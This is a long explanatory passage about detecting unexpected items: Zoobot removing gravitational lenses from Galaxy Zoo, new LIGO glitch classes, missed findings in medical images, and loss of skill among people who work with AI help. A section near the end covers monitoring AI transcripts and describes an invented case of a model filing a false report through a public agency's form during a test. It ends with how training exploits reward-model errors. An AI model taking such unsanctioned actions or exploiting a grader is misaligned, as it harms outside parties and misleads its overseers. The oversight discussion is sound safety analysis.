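### Gravitational lenses among withdrawn galaxies

In those early projects, volunteers saw every object in the sample. In newer versions of Galaxy Zoo, Zoobot helps decide which galaxies they see. *Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn* (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) describes one such version, which used very sensitive images of a patch of sky that Euclid also observes. At least 40 volunteers classified each of the first 16,671 images. The team trained Zoobot further on those classifications, then used it to manage a second batch of 30,676 images.

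Volunteers first classified each galaxy as smooth or as having "features or disk", with a third option for stars and faulty images. Once Zoobot predicted with 90% confidence that fewer than 20% of volunteers would choose "features or disk", it removed the galaxy from the project. Each week the team retrained Zoobot on the new votes and ran it again on the remaining galaxies.

Zoobot withdrew 77.8% of the galaxies in the second batch early, half of them after four votes or fewer, including 528 that no volunteer had seen. The average image in this batch needed 14 votes instead of 40, and volunteers spent less of their time on featureless blobs. This method sorted galaxies well by general shape. Only 3% of those withdrawn with fewer than five votes had a majority for "features or disk".

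The last question asked volunteers about rare features such as rings and the arcs of gravitational lenses. The team left it out of Zoobot's training because, unlike the other questions, it allowed several answers. Zoobot therefore withdrew galaxies without predicting whether they contained an arc. A galaxy that acts as a lens can itself be smooth, with a faint arc beside it as the only sign. Zoobot could correctly predict how volunteers would answer the first question about such a galaxy and still remove the lens from their view.

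Near the end of the project, the team took a second look at 22,587 galaxies that volunteers had not fully classified, excluding those that Zoobot had classified as stars or faulty images. The team showed these galaxies in a mobile app with a single question, whether the image contained a gravitational lens. The app stopped showing a galaxy after ten answers, or after six if they were all "no".

In the main project, volunteers could report a lens by answering the rare features question or by tagging the image on the discussion board. The lead author removed clear mistakes from all three sets of candidates, which left 122. Lens specialists then graded these, using both Euclid's images and the originals, and kept 57. Euclid researchers already knew of six, so 51 were new. The specialists gave 15 of the new lenses the top grade and 27 the lowest, so many are still uncertain.

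| How volunteers reported the lens | Candidates | Lenses kept by specialists | Found only this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare features question | 179 | 23 | 2 |
| Tags on the discussion board | 467 | 34 | 11 |
| Mobile app | 501 | 23 | 21 |

More than a third of the lenses turned up only in the app. Zoobot may not explain every case, because people who are asked only about lenses may spot arcs that they would overlook at the end of a long series of questions. The tags also revealed 11 lenses that the rare features question had missed, which suggests that the question was not a good way to find them. The team had counted a galaxy as a candidate only if at least six people answered "lens or arc", so a galaxy withdrawn after four votes could never qualify.

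Pearson and colleagues could have separated these explanations by also showing some fully classified galaxies in the app. Any new lenses among those would have been ones that people had missed without Zoobot's involvement.

The app's users found about one lens per 1,000 galaxies, which is a minimum because they may have missed some too. At that rate, a random check of 500 withdrawn galaxies would have had a 60% chance of finding no lenses. The count also excludes about 300,000 fainter sources that the team had dropped at the start because most would have looked featureless. Dropping them was a sensible use of volunteers' time, but it meant that neither the volunteers nor Zoobot examined them for lenses.

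### New kinds of noise in old classes

When Galaxy Zoo announced a later project with 820,000 Euclid images, it explained that Zoobot would send volunteers the galaxies it was not confident about, "perhaps because the galaxy is unusual". This works if unusual items make a classifier less confident, but experience with gravitational-wave detectors shows that they often don't have that effect.

The two LIGO detectors, in Livingston, Louisiana, and Hanford, Washington, measure tiny distortions of space caused by events such as collisions between black holes. They also pick up short bursts of noise, called glitches, which can hide or imitate a real signal. The Gravity Spy project turns each glitch into pictures of how its frequencies change over time. A learned classifier sorts the pictures into classes, and volunteers check the results. The most experienced volunteers look for new kinds of glitch.

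The classifier gives each class a raw score s and then converts the scores into confidences:

confidence in a class = e^(its raw score) / sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a glitch raw scores of 6, 1 and 0. Its confidence in the first class is 403 / 407, or 99%. Another glitch fits every class worse and gets 2, −3 and −4. The confidence in the first class is again 99%, because only the differences between the scores matter. High confidence therefore means that one class fits much better than the others, but that class may still fit badly.

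Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023) report in *Gravity Spy* that the project planned to test new volunteers on glitches the classifier had labelled with high confidence, but dropped the plan because some of those labels were wrong.

The largest known example dates from the detectors' third observing run, in 2019 and 2020. LIGO staff noticed a new kind of glitch, caused by stray light when the ground shakes, and named it Fast Scattering. Volunteers independently identified the same kind and called it Crown. *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data* (Soni, Berry and colleagues, 2021) describes two clues that revealed it at Livingston. The classifier had put about 12% of the glitches into "None of the Above", and some of the glitches in an older class, Scattered Light, were too short to belong there.

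To teach the classifier the new class, the researchers picked 400 of these glitches from Scattered Light, all of which the old classifier had labelled with over 90% confidence. After retraining, Fast Scattering made up 27.1% of the Livingston glitches that the classifier labelled with high confidence, more than any other class. The share was 24.0% with a version trained on the volunteers' examples, so the figure depends on who chose the examples. In either case, one of the most common kinds of noise at the site had been missing from the classifier's list of classes.

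The researchers then removed "None of the Above" from the retrained classifier because they had now named the main new classes, though they meant to restore it for later runs. Removing it probably made that run's results cleaner. But it had provided one of the two clues, and a classifier without such a class has to assign the next new kind of glitch to one of the classes it already has.

Mackenzie, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Hunting for new glitches in LIGO data using community science*, investigated two further proposals from volunteers. The first, in November 2024, concerned glitches that looked like a field of flames, all recorded at Livingston on 18 August that year. Volunteers read the detector's public logs and suggested that the cause was a fault in the photon calibrator, a laser device used to calibrate the detector. The researchers found that nearly all of these glitches occurred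 in less than an hour, while the calibrator in one arm was malfunctioning, and there were no more after the repair.

The classifier had mostly labelled these glitches as Fast Scattering or Extremely Loud. Extremely Loud is a mixed class for any very strong glitch, so that label did no harm. The Fast Scattering label could have misled anybody studying the effects of ground motion. Gravity Spy does not show volunteers the glitches in strict chronological order, so it is more impressive that they recognised these as a group. The project decided not to add a class for these glitches because the fault that caused them is unlikely to return.

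The second proposal dated from May 2019. Volunteers had collected long, untidy glitches under the name Vibration, while the classifier was putting most of them into Scattered Light or another old class, Scratchy. Mackenzie and colleagues compared the times of the Livingston examples with a thunderstorm record based on microphones at the site and found that 90% of the examples coincided with a storm. Some of the others may have come from human activity, such as liquid nitrogen deliveries.

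If storms take up only a small part of the detector's time, this is strong evidence about the cause. It does not mean that storms cause 90% of all Vibration glitches, because the volunteers collected examples that resembled each other rather than a random sample. To estimate how common the class is, the project would have to retrain the classifier, as Soni and colleagues did for Fast Scattering.

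Mackenzie and colleagues say that the project will add the Vibration class six years after it was proposed. After volunteers noticed a new class, a LIGO scientist had to check it. Volunteers have written more than 30 proposals for new classes, and Zevin and colleagues acknowledge that some went unanswered for many months. The students who helped review them had little time and moved on to other work.

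### What people overlook

In studies, doctors have been worse at noticing the unexpected than these examples suggest. Drew and colleagues (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules (small growths). They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not notice it, though eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

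Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to something else. Radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a similar experiment with findings that would matter to a patient. Fifty radiologists searched for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes.

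The review also includes case reports. In one, a 15-centimetre piece of catheter stayed in a patient's body for 12 years, although doctors had several chances to see it on X-rays and CT scans. In another, a patient diagnosed with tuberculosis died of an undiagnosed lymphoma. The cancer cells in the lymph node biopsy may have looked too much like tuberculosis. These cases show that trained people can miss such things but, like the astronomers' successes, they can't be used to estimate how often.

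A study of brain scans from 60 patients with a known kind of lesion gives a better idea of how much expectations matter. In routine readings, neuroradiologists missed the lesions in 21 patients. But two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. The Galaxy Zoo app may have benefited from the same effect, since its users knew exactly what to look for.

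Experience does not reliably prevent people from missing unusual features. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. Robson and Tangen interpret this as a sign of expertise, because experts have learned to filter out whatever doesn't help them match prints. In the lung experiment, the experts did slightly better than the 25 people without medical training, none of whom saw the gorilla, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

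Hults and colleagues note that people also tend to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. A classifier that removes ordinary images may help, because a larger share of the remaining images contain what the person is searching for. It would not help with anything the classifier removed by mistake.

Galaxy Zoo compensates for individual lapses by showing each galaxy to many volunteers. If each volunteer has a 5% chance of noticing something odd and asking about it, the chance that at least one of 40 volunteers asks is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. With only four volunteers, it is 19%. Four votes may be enough to decide that a galaxy is smooth, but withdrawing it that early makes volunteers much more likely to miss something unexpected. A hospital with one or two readers per mammogram always has this disadvantage, and its readers are looking for a specific disease.

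### Machine searches for anomalies

Programs can also search for unusual items directly. David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez, two astronomers at the European Space Agency, did this in 2025 with a program called AnomalyMatch. The user marks a few images as anomalous or normal. The program learns from these and from many unmarked images, then ranks the rest by how anomalous they seem. The user checks the images near the top of the list, corrects the mistakes and runs the program again.

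O'Ryan and Gómez applied a learned classifier to nearly 100 million small images cut from the Hubble telescope's archive. In two to three days, it led them to more than 1,300 unusual objects, most of them new to the scientific literature. Many were colliding galaxies or possible gravitational lenses, and a few dozen fitted no known class. A person viewing one image per second without a break would need more than three years to see every image.

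So software can also find the unexpected. Zoobot and the Gravity Spy classifier missed unusual items partly because their developers had trained them to do something else. AnomalyMatch still needs people to mark the first examples and judge the results. Its ranking is based on the kinds of anomaly its user has marked, so an object unlike any of them may rank low. The search doesn't estimate how many such objects remain in the archive.

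Gravity Spy volunteers who find a strange glitch can use a tool that searches the whole collection for the glitches most like it. The tool compares glitches using features that the classifier has learned, so the same network that puts a new kind of glitch into the wrong class can still help to gather more examples of it. In each of these projects, it has worked well to have a person notice one odd item and a program find the others.

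### Unusual actions by AI systems

AI developers need to find unusual events in the records of their models' actions. Suppose a company gives a model live internet access during a test, and the model submits a false report through a public agency's online form. Agency staff mark the report as spam. Two months later, the company searches its old test records and finds out what happened.

In this invented example, marking the report as spam limits the harm, but it may also mean that nobody asks who sent it. Similarly, several people saw Hanny's Voorwerp before somebody asked about it.

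A real case of this kind would prove that a model can take such an action and that the action can go unnoticed for weeks. The number of cases a developer finds would still be a poor guide to how often they happen, because it depends on how hard the developer looks. A developer that reports ten cases may have a worse model than one that reports none, or may have searched more thoroughly.

To estimate the rate, people would have to read a random sample of transcripts. If they read n transcripts and find no cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Finding none in 3,000 would therefore suggest a rate below about 1 in 1,000, but a developer with a million transcripts could still have up to 1,000 cases. Finding cases that rare takes a targeted search.

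Once a developer knows of one case, a targeted search for others can be simple. The astronomers who looked for more stars like Boyajian's used a rule based on the depth and length of each dip. Similarly, a developer could list every form a model submitted to a website outside the test environment. Most results might be harmless, just as nearly all of the 1,000 stars were ordinary, but people could check them. The same rule could run during later tests and raise an alarm within minutes.

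An AI judge could read all the transcripts. If it is told to choose from a fixed list of problems, it may put a new kind of problem in an old category or pass it as harmless, much as the Gravity Spy classifier did with new glitches. Unlike that classifier, a language model can also describe something that is not on the list, if the developer asks it to. It is hard to test how well judges do this with truly new failures, because the testers have to think of the failures first. Somebody also has to read the descriptions. If a judge reported something odd in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts, a million transcripts would produce 1,000 reports, and Gravity Spy's scientists struggled to keep up with about 30.

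## Human skill after classifiers take over

Hospitals and telescope projects rely on people to catch a classifier's mistakes, label new samples and take over when it fails. This works only if people who use a classifier every day can still do the task without it.

### Skill loss, missing skill and automation bias

Skill loss can only happen to a doctor who could once read images well alone. A doctor who trained with the classifier from the start may never have learned that skill. Automation bias is a separate problem from both, because it can affect a doctor who still reads well alone.

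Automation bias is easier to study than skill loss or beginners' failure to acquire a skill. Researchers show people some wrong suggestions and compare their answers with the ones they gave to the same images unaided. To show skill loss, researchers have to test people unaided before the classifier arrives and again after months of use. They also need a comparison group that never used it, because patients, equipment and working conditions change too. To find out whether beginners fail to acquire a skill, researchers would randomly assign them to learn with or without the classifier and later test everyone without it.

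*AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, describes skill loss as the result of many small acts of delegation, each of which may be reasonable. Doctors may also put the attention that AI frees to good use. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame of a video for growths may spend more effort exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI program is absent or wrong.

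### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for and removing adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. Detection programs mark possible growths on the screen.

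Four Polish centres introduced such a program in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The program was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used these examinations to measure how well the doctors now worked unaided. They compared roughly three months before the program's introduction with three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after it to give the doctors time to get used to the program.

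The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the program was introduced and in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%) afterwards. The difference was −6.0 percentage points (95% interval −10.5 to −1.6).

The detection rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

| Centre | Before | After, without the program | Change, in points |
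|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues point out that the falls at centres 1 and 3, the two largest, may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, because it should also have raised results at centres that started unusually low.

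### Objections to the Polish study

The before-and-after comparison is open to an obvious objection because it was not randomised. The trial randomised only whether the program was on or off after it arrived. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the program arrived. But the researchers could not adjust for differences they had not recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

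Workload and how patients came to be examined may matter more. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the AI program. People from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they hurried.

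With the program on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% they had found before the program was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a warning that if using a program makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare examinations with and without it will exaggerate its benefit. The figures could also be explained by later patients having fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection rates both with and without the program.

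*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. The data support this objection only weakly. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, similar to the fall of about 21% in the detection rate. The fall in the average was not statistically significant because it was measured less precisely. Advanced adenomas stayed level at about 6 per 100 examinations, but they were so few that the data could not rule out a fall of nearly half.

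The researchers chose the short window to limit slow changes in patients and practice, and they argue that such experienced doctors would not otherwise change much in a few months. But it would also be surprising if people with decades of practice forgot how to recognise an adenoma in that time. They may instead have paid less attention because they had got used to the program's markers. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when a program was helping them. Lower attention would harm patients as much as lost knowledge, but it might be quicker to reverse.

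In a reply to several letters in the same journal, Budzyń and two colleagues described their work as generating a hypothesis and asked for trials to test it. The result is a reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that the program caused the fall, because no group of doctors went through the same six months without it.

### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at a Japanese hospital over a much longer period, from 2021 to 2023, when half of the examination rooms had a detection program. They matched patients examined with and without the program on their recorded characteristics, which left 2,356 in each group. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors did these examinations.

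Unaided detection did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the program arrived got better at unaided examinations, and the others stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one hospital and that some of its researchers had developed the program. (The editorial also says that the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all 19 Polish doctors were experienced.)

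Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the program. If the program slowed that improvement, the study would not have detected the harm.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, reports that doctors found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the group without the program. The letter suggests that the program distracts doctors with tiny growths. That is possible, but the hospital had not assigned patients at random, and a difference this large could also mean that more patients with cancer were examined without the program. In either case, a steady adenoma detection rate doesn't guarantee that doctors are still finding the growths that matter most.

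The closest thing to a direct test of skill loss came from Norway in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without a detection program, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted the share in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more, because this measure needs no laboratory result.

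| Doctors | Before the program | With the program | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the program. After it was removed, their combined detection rate was still somewhat higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start each did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so they lowered the combined rate less than they had before. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed throughout. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the program had neither taught the doctors anything lasting nor damaged their skills.

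The margin of error is wide enough to include a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. These doctors got no measurable benefit from the program, so they may have paid little attention to it and had little chance to come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary practice could have made up for some harm.

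Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their result with the Polish one. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without the program, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If relying on the program makes doctors less watchful, they may recover once they know it won't return the next day. The Polish effect would then be real but temporary. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning doctors to alternate, always use the program or never use it, and then comparing how the three groups perform without it. None of the three studies had a group of doctors who never used the program.

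### Wrong suggestions in radiology and pathology

The evidence for automation bias is firmer because researchers can decide which suggestions will be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the experiment involved 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, and the suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main part. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports how often the radiologists chose the right rating.

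| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Experience helped, but the first column doesn't show how much, because all three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. A hospital that monitored only easy cases would not learn which of its radiologists could catch an error.

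These figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms on their own, so some of the gap could come from harder images. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment that made this comparison, in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with a program and once without. When the program marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the program. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. But there were only three readers at each level of experience, so the very experienced ones may just have been unusually independent.

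Pathologists face a similar problem when they estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Some genetic tests need at least 25%, and an overestimate can lead doctors to trust an unreliable test result. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained pathology staff to estimate this percentage in 20 images. Two weeks later they estimated it again with help from a real program, which was accurate on about half the images. In both sessions, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

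The program reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of 560 aided estimates (7%), participants switched from the right side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side, in agreement with the program. They switched from wrong to right in 29. The program therefore did slightly more harm than good to decisions about whether a sample was suitable for testing.

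These harmful switches happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Time pressure did seem to make them worse, with an average error of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but the groups were small enough to make this difference uncertain. Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the program. A person who estimates the same image twice can give answers on different sides of 25% by chance, and the experiment had no second round without the program to measure how often this happens.

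In a further analysis, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026) found that participants gave the program's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. Somebody who first said 20% and then saw a suggestion of 40% would typically settle near 30%. This is sensible if both estimates are about equally good, but it becomes a problem when the program is badly wrong, because the participant still moves about halfway towards its estimate. Participants with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the program less.

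### Trainees who learn with a classifier

Trainees have less experience to protect them from wrong suggestions, and they may also learn less if the classifier does the difficult part. The small amount of evidence from colonoscopy suggests that training with a classifier may instead help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent work of doctors trained with a detection program and doctors trained conventionally. The first group did better on measures of quality. But the study used past records of only six doctors, so one or two talented people in that group could account for the result.

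In radiology, researchers have mostly studied what trainees do while using the program. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainees why they changed their readings of mammograms after seeing a program's output. When they changed the rating, they sometimes said the program had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, which could well be useful teaching. When only their confidence changed, they usually said they trusted the program more than themselves. The researchers did not test the trainees without the program afterwards, so it is unclear whether the trainees had learned to spot the features they had overlooked.

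A similar test for pathology trainees would be straightforward. A hospital could have half of them grade biopsies with a program's suggestions for six months and the other half without, then have everyone grade the same new biopsies without suggestions. The second group should still get feedback from specialists, since trainees normally get it and may learn more from it than from the program.

### Measuring unaided skill

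*AI as Teammate* calls skill loss the most visible harm to trainees, because people do worse in assessments they used to pass. But the loss is visible only when somebody assesses them without the machine, since in normal work the machine's help hides most of it.

Suppose a classifier catches 85% of cancers and a radiologist accepts all of its correct flags. Reading alone, she would catch 80% of all cancers, including half of those the classifier misses, so together they catch 92.5%. Over several years, her unaided sensitivity falls to 60%, and she catches only a quarter of the classifier's misses. Together they still catch nearly 89%. By the formula used earlier for drift, a hospital would need about 435 confirmed cancers to notice the decline in their joint performance, but only about 36 to notice the decline in her unaided sensitivity if she read without the classifier. Before the hospital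 had enough cases, her decline would become obvious only if the classifier broke down.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found the same gap in an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI system for help. Predictions based on assisted performance overestimated how well participants who had used the AI would later do without it. People who asked for help also did worse later, though weaker solvers may be more likely to ask.

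A drop in performance when a classifier is switched off doesn't prove that people have lost skill. If a radiologist catches 90% of cancers with a classifier and 80% without it, the radiologist's own skill may be unchanged and the classifier may just be good. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates the immediate effect of removing a tool from the lasting effect of having used it. Measuring the lasting effect requires testing people on new items some time later and comparing them with people who spent the same time differently. Suppose beginners who practised with AI later score 70% without it, beginners who practised alone score 78%, and beginners who did not practise at all score 70%. Practising with AI did not reduce the beginners' skill, but it did not improve it either, whereas practising alone did.

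Hospitals can take three practical steps. The first is to measure how well their staff read images unaided, which has to happen before the classifier is introduced. A hospital that already uses the classifier can look for old unaided readings in its records, but the patients and equipment may have been different.

Regular unaided work can then show whether performance is changing, and it gives people practice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI off and separate audits of work with and without it. The Polish trial did something similar, switching its program on and off by date. If the program helps, patients examined on the off days get slightly worse care, so a hospital has to decide how much unaided work is justified. For mammograms, it can reduce the harm by asking radiologists for a reading before showing them the classifier's answer. *Artificial Intelligence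 for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the first decision, the AI result and the final decision, and counting how often people change a right answer to a wrong one, which measures automation bias in routine work. Some sessions should still have no AI, because knowing that help is coming can affect the first reading, as it did in the English prostate study.

Measuring skill from unaided work is slow when the thing being looked for is uncommon or depends on the patient. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a study needs about 820 colonoscopies before and 820 after. The 19 Polish doctors averaged about 42 unaided examinations each in the earlier period, too few to reveal much about any one of them.

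Test sets with known answers measure skill faster, because a hospital can include as many cancers as it likes. The British test scheme for mammogram readers could be used this way if readers took the test before a classifier was introduced and every year afterwards. The images must be new to the readers each time but equally difficult, or the scores will reflect memory or differences in difficulty. Even then, one reader's score on 50 cancers has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a single bad result is a reason to test again. People may also concentrate harder in a test than at work, so a test might have missed the Polish doctors' decline if they had become less attentive without losing knowledge.

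### Programmers who learn with AI help

AI developers also depend on people who can find mistakes in a machine's work. For code, this means reading a program somebody else wrote and working out why it fails. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI help affects the learning of these skills. According to an account of the study published by the AI company Anthropic, 52 mostly junior programmers were given two tasks using a code library they did not know. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, then gave everyone a quiz to take without AI.

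The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the participants knew the library beforehand, so the lower scores are evidence that people failed to learn a skill, not that they lost one. They took the quiz immediately after the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether the gap would last.

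The researchers also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Gradually handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
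| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as those who had no AI. This suggests that programmers can use AI without learning less, but the participants chose how to work. Those who wanted to understand the library may have asked more questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway. The groups were also tiny. Researchers would have to assign the methods at random to find out whether the method matters.

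Other experiments suggest that motivation is part of the problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had solved problems with AI help solved fewer and skipped more after losing it than people who had never had it. In the first experiment, more people dropped out of the group without AI, which may have exaggerated the difference. The researchers addressed this in a second experiment. Giving up sooner differs from not knowing how to solve a problem, and it resembles what may have happened to the Polish doctors' attention.

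Studies of ordinary AI use are much larger but often lack a test of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records from deployed AI systems contain millions of observations but no learning outcomes. Competitive programming is a partial exception, because some contests forbid AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a practice site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly if they had not reached the main supervised contests, but there was no such link among users who had. Contests without AI may therefore help identify people who used it and still learned, though the study was not an experiment.

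### People who evaluate AI outputs

None of these studies tested people whose job is to rate AI outputs or review them for safety. The nearest evidence is on members of the public judging news items, which also involves deciding whether something plausible is true.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 people to judge whether pictures with headlines were real or fake, in sessions spread over four weeks. In each session, participants judged some items, discussed them with an AI system, judged them again, and then judged new ones alone. Accuracy improved by 21% on average during the discussions. Unaided accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

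This apparent loss of skill may have another explanation. People also judged items alone at the beginning of each session, and their accuracy on those did not change significantly. If they had become worse at recognising fakes, it should have fallen too. They may instead have been tired or less careful after the discussions. Each person judged only a few items per session, and as Trattner points out, no group did the same work without AI. The researchers had also removed the items that their AI system got wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether people became worse at catching its mistakes.

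An earlier experiment did include AI mistakes. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports that people were less likely to believe true headlines after ChatGPT had wrongly labelled them false. An evaluator who reads an AI-written critique before grading an answer could be misled in the same way. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since then, so wrong labels are rarer, but people may also be less inclined to question them.

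A developer could study its own evaluators more directly. Before introducing AI critiques, it would ask all its evaluators to look for planted errors in a set of answers. It would then assign half of them at random to work with critiques for three months, and test everyone afterwards on new answers without critiques. If evaluators who had worked without critiques found 60% of the errors and those who had used them found 50%, about 390 judgements from each group would be enough to detect the difference. Twenty evaluators per group could provide these in a day or two, though the developer would need somewhat more judgements because those made by the same person tend to be alike.

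The final test should use answers that are as hard to judge as those in the first. Otherwise, evaluators might seem to have lost skill because newer models make subtler mistakes. On some tasks, evaluators could not find the errors unaided even at the start, so the developer would have to test how well they use critiques, including wrong ones.

If evaluators do lose skill, scores from an AI judge that is corrected against their labels can become less accurate too. A developer that corrects the judge with a small sample of human labels assumes that those labels are right. When evaluators start to overlook errors that the judge catches, the correction will count the judge's correct verdicts as false alarms and raise the estimated quality of the model being graded.

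## Evaluators that the judged system is trained to satisfy

An AI judge may match skilled evaluators on a test set and still mislead developers who use it to train a model. Training pushes the model towards answers that the judge scores highly, so the judge soon has to grade answers unlike those in the test set. Tumours, by contrast, do not change their appearance in response to a classifier's errors.

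### How training finds a judge's errors

Training a model against a reward model is a form of reinforcement learning, which repeats a short cycle:

1. The model in training writes several answers to a request.
2. The reward model gives each answer a score.
3. A program adjusts the numbers inside the model in training so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.
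4. The changed model writes new answers, and the cycle starts again.

Nothing in this cycle checks why an answer scored well. Training reinforces an answer that the reward model overrates by 2 points as strongly as one that is really 2 points better.

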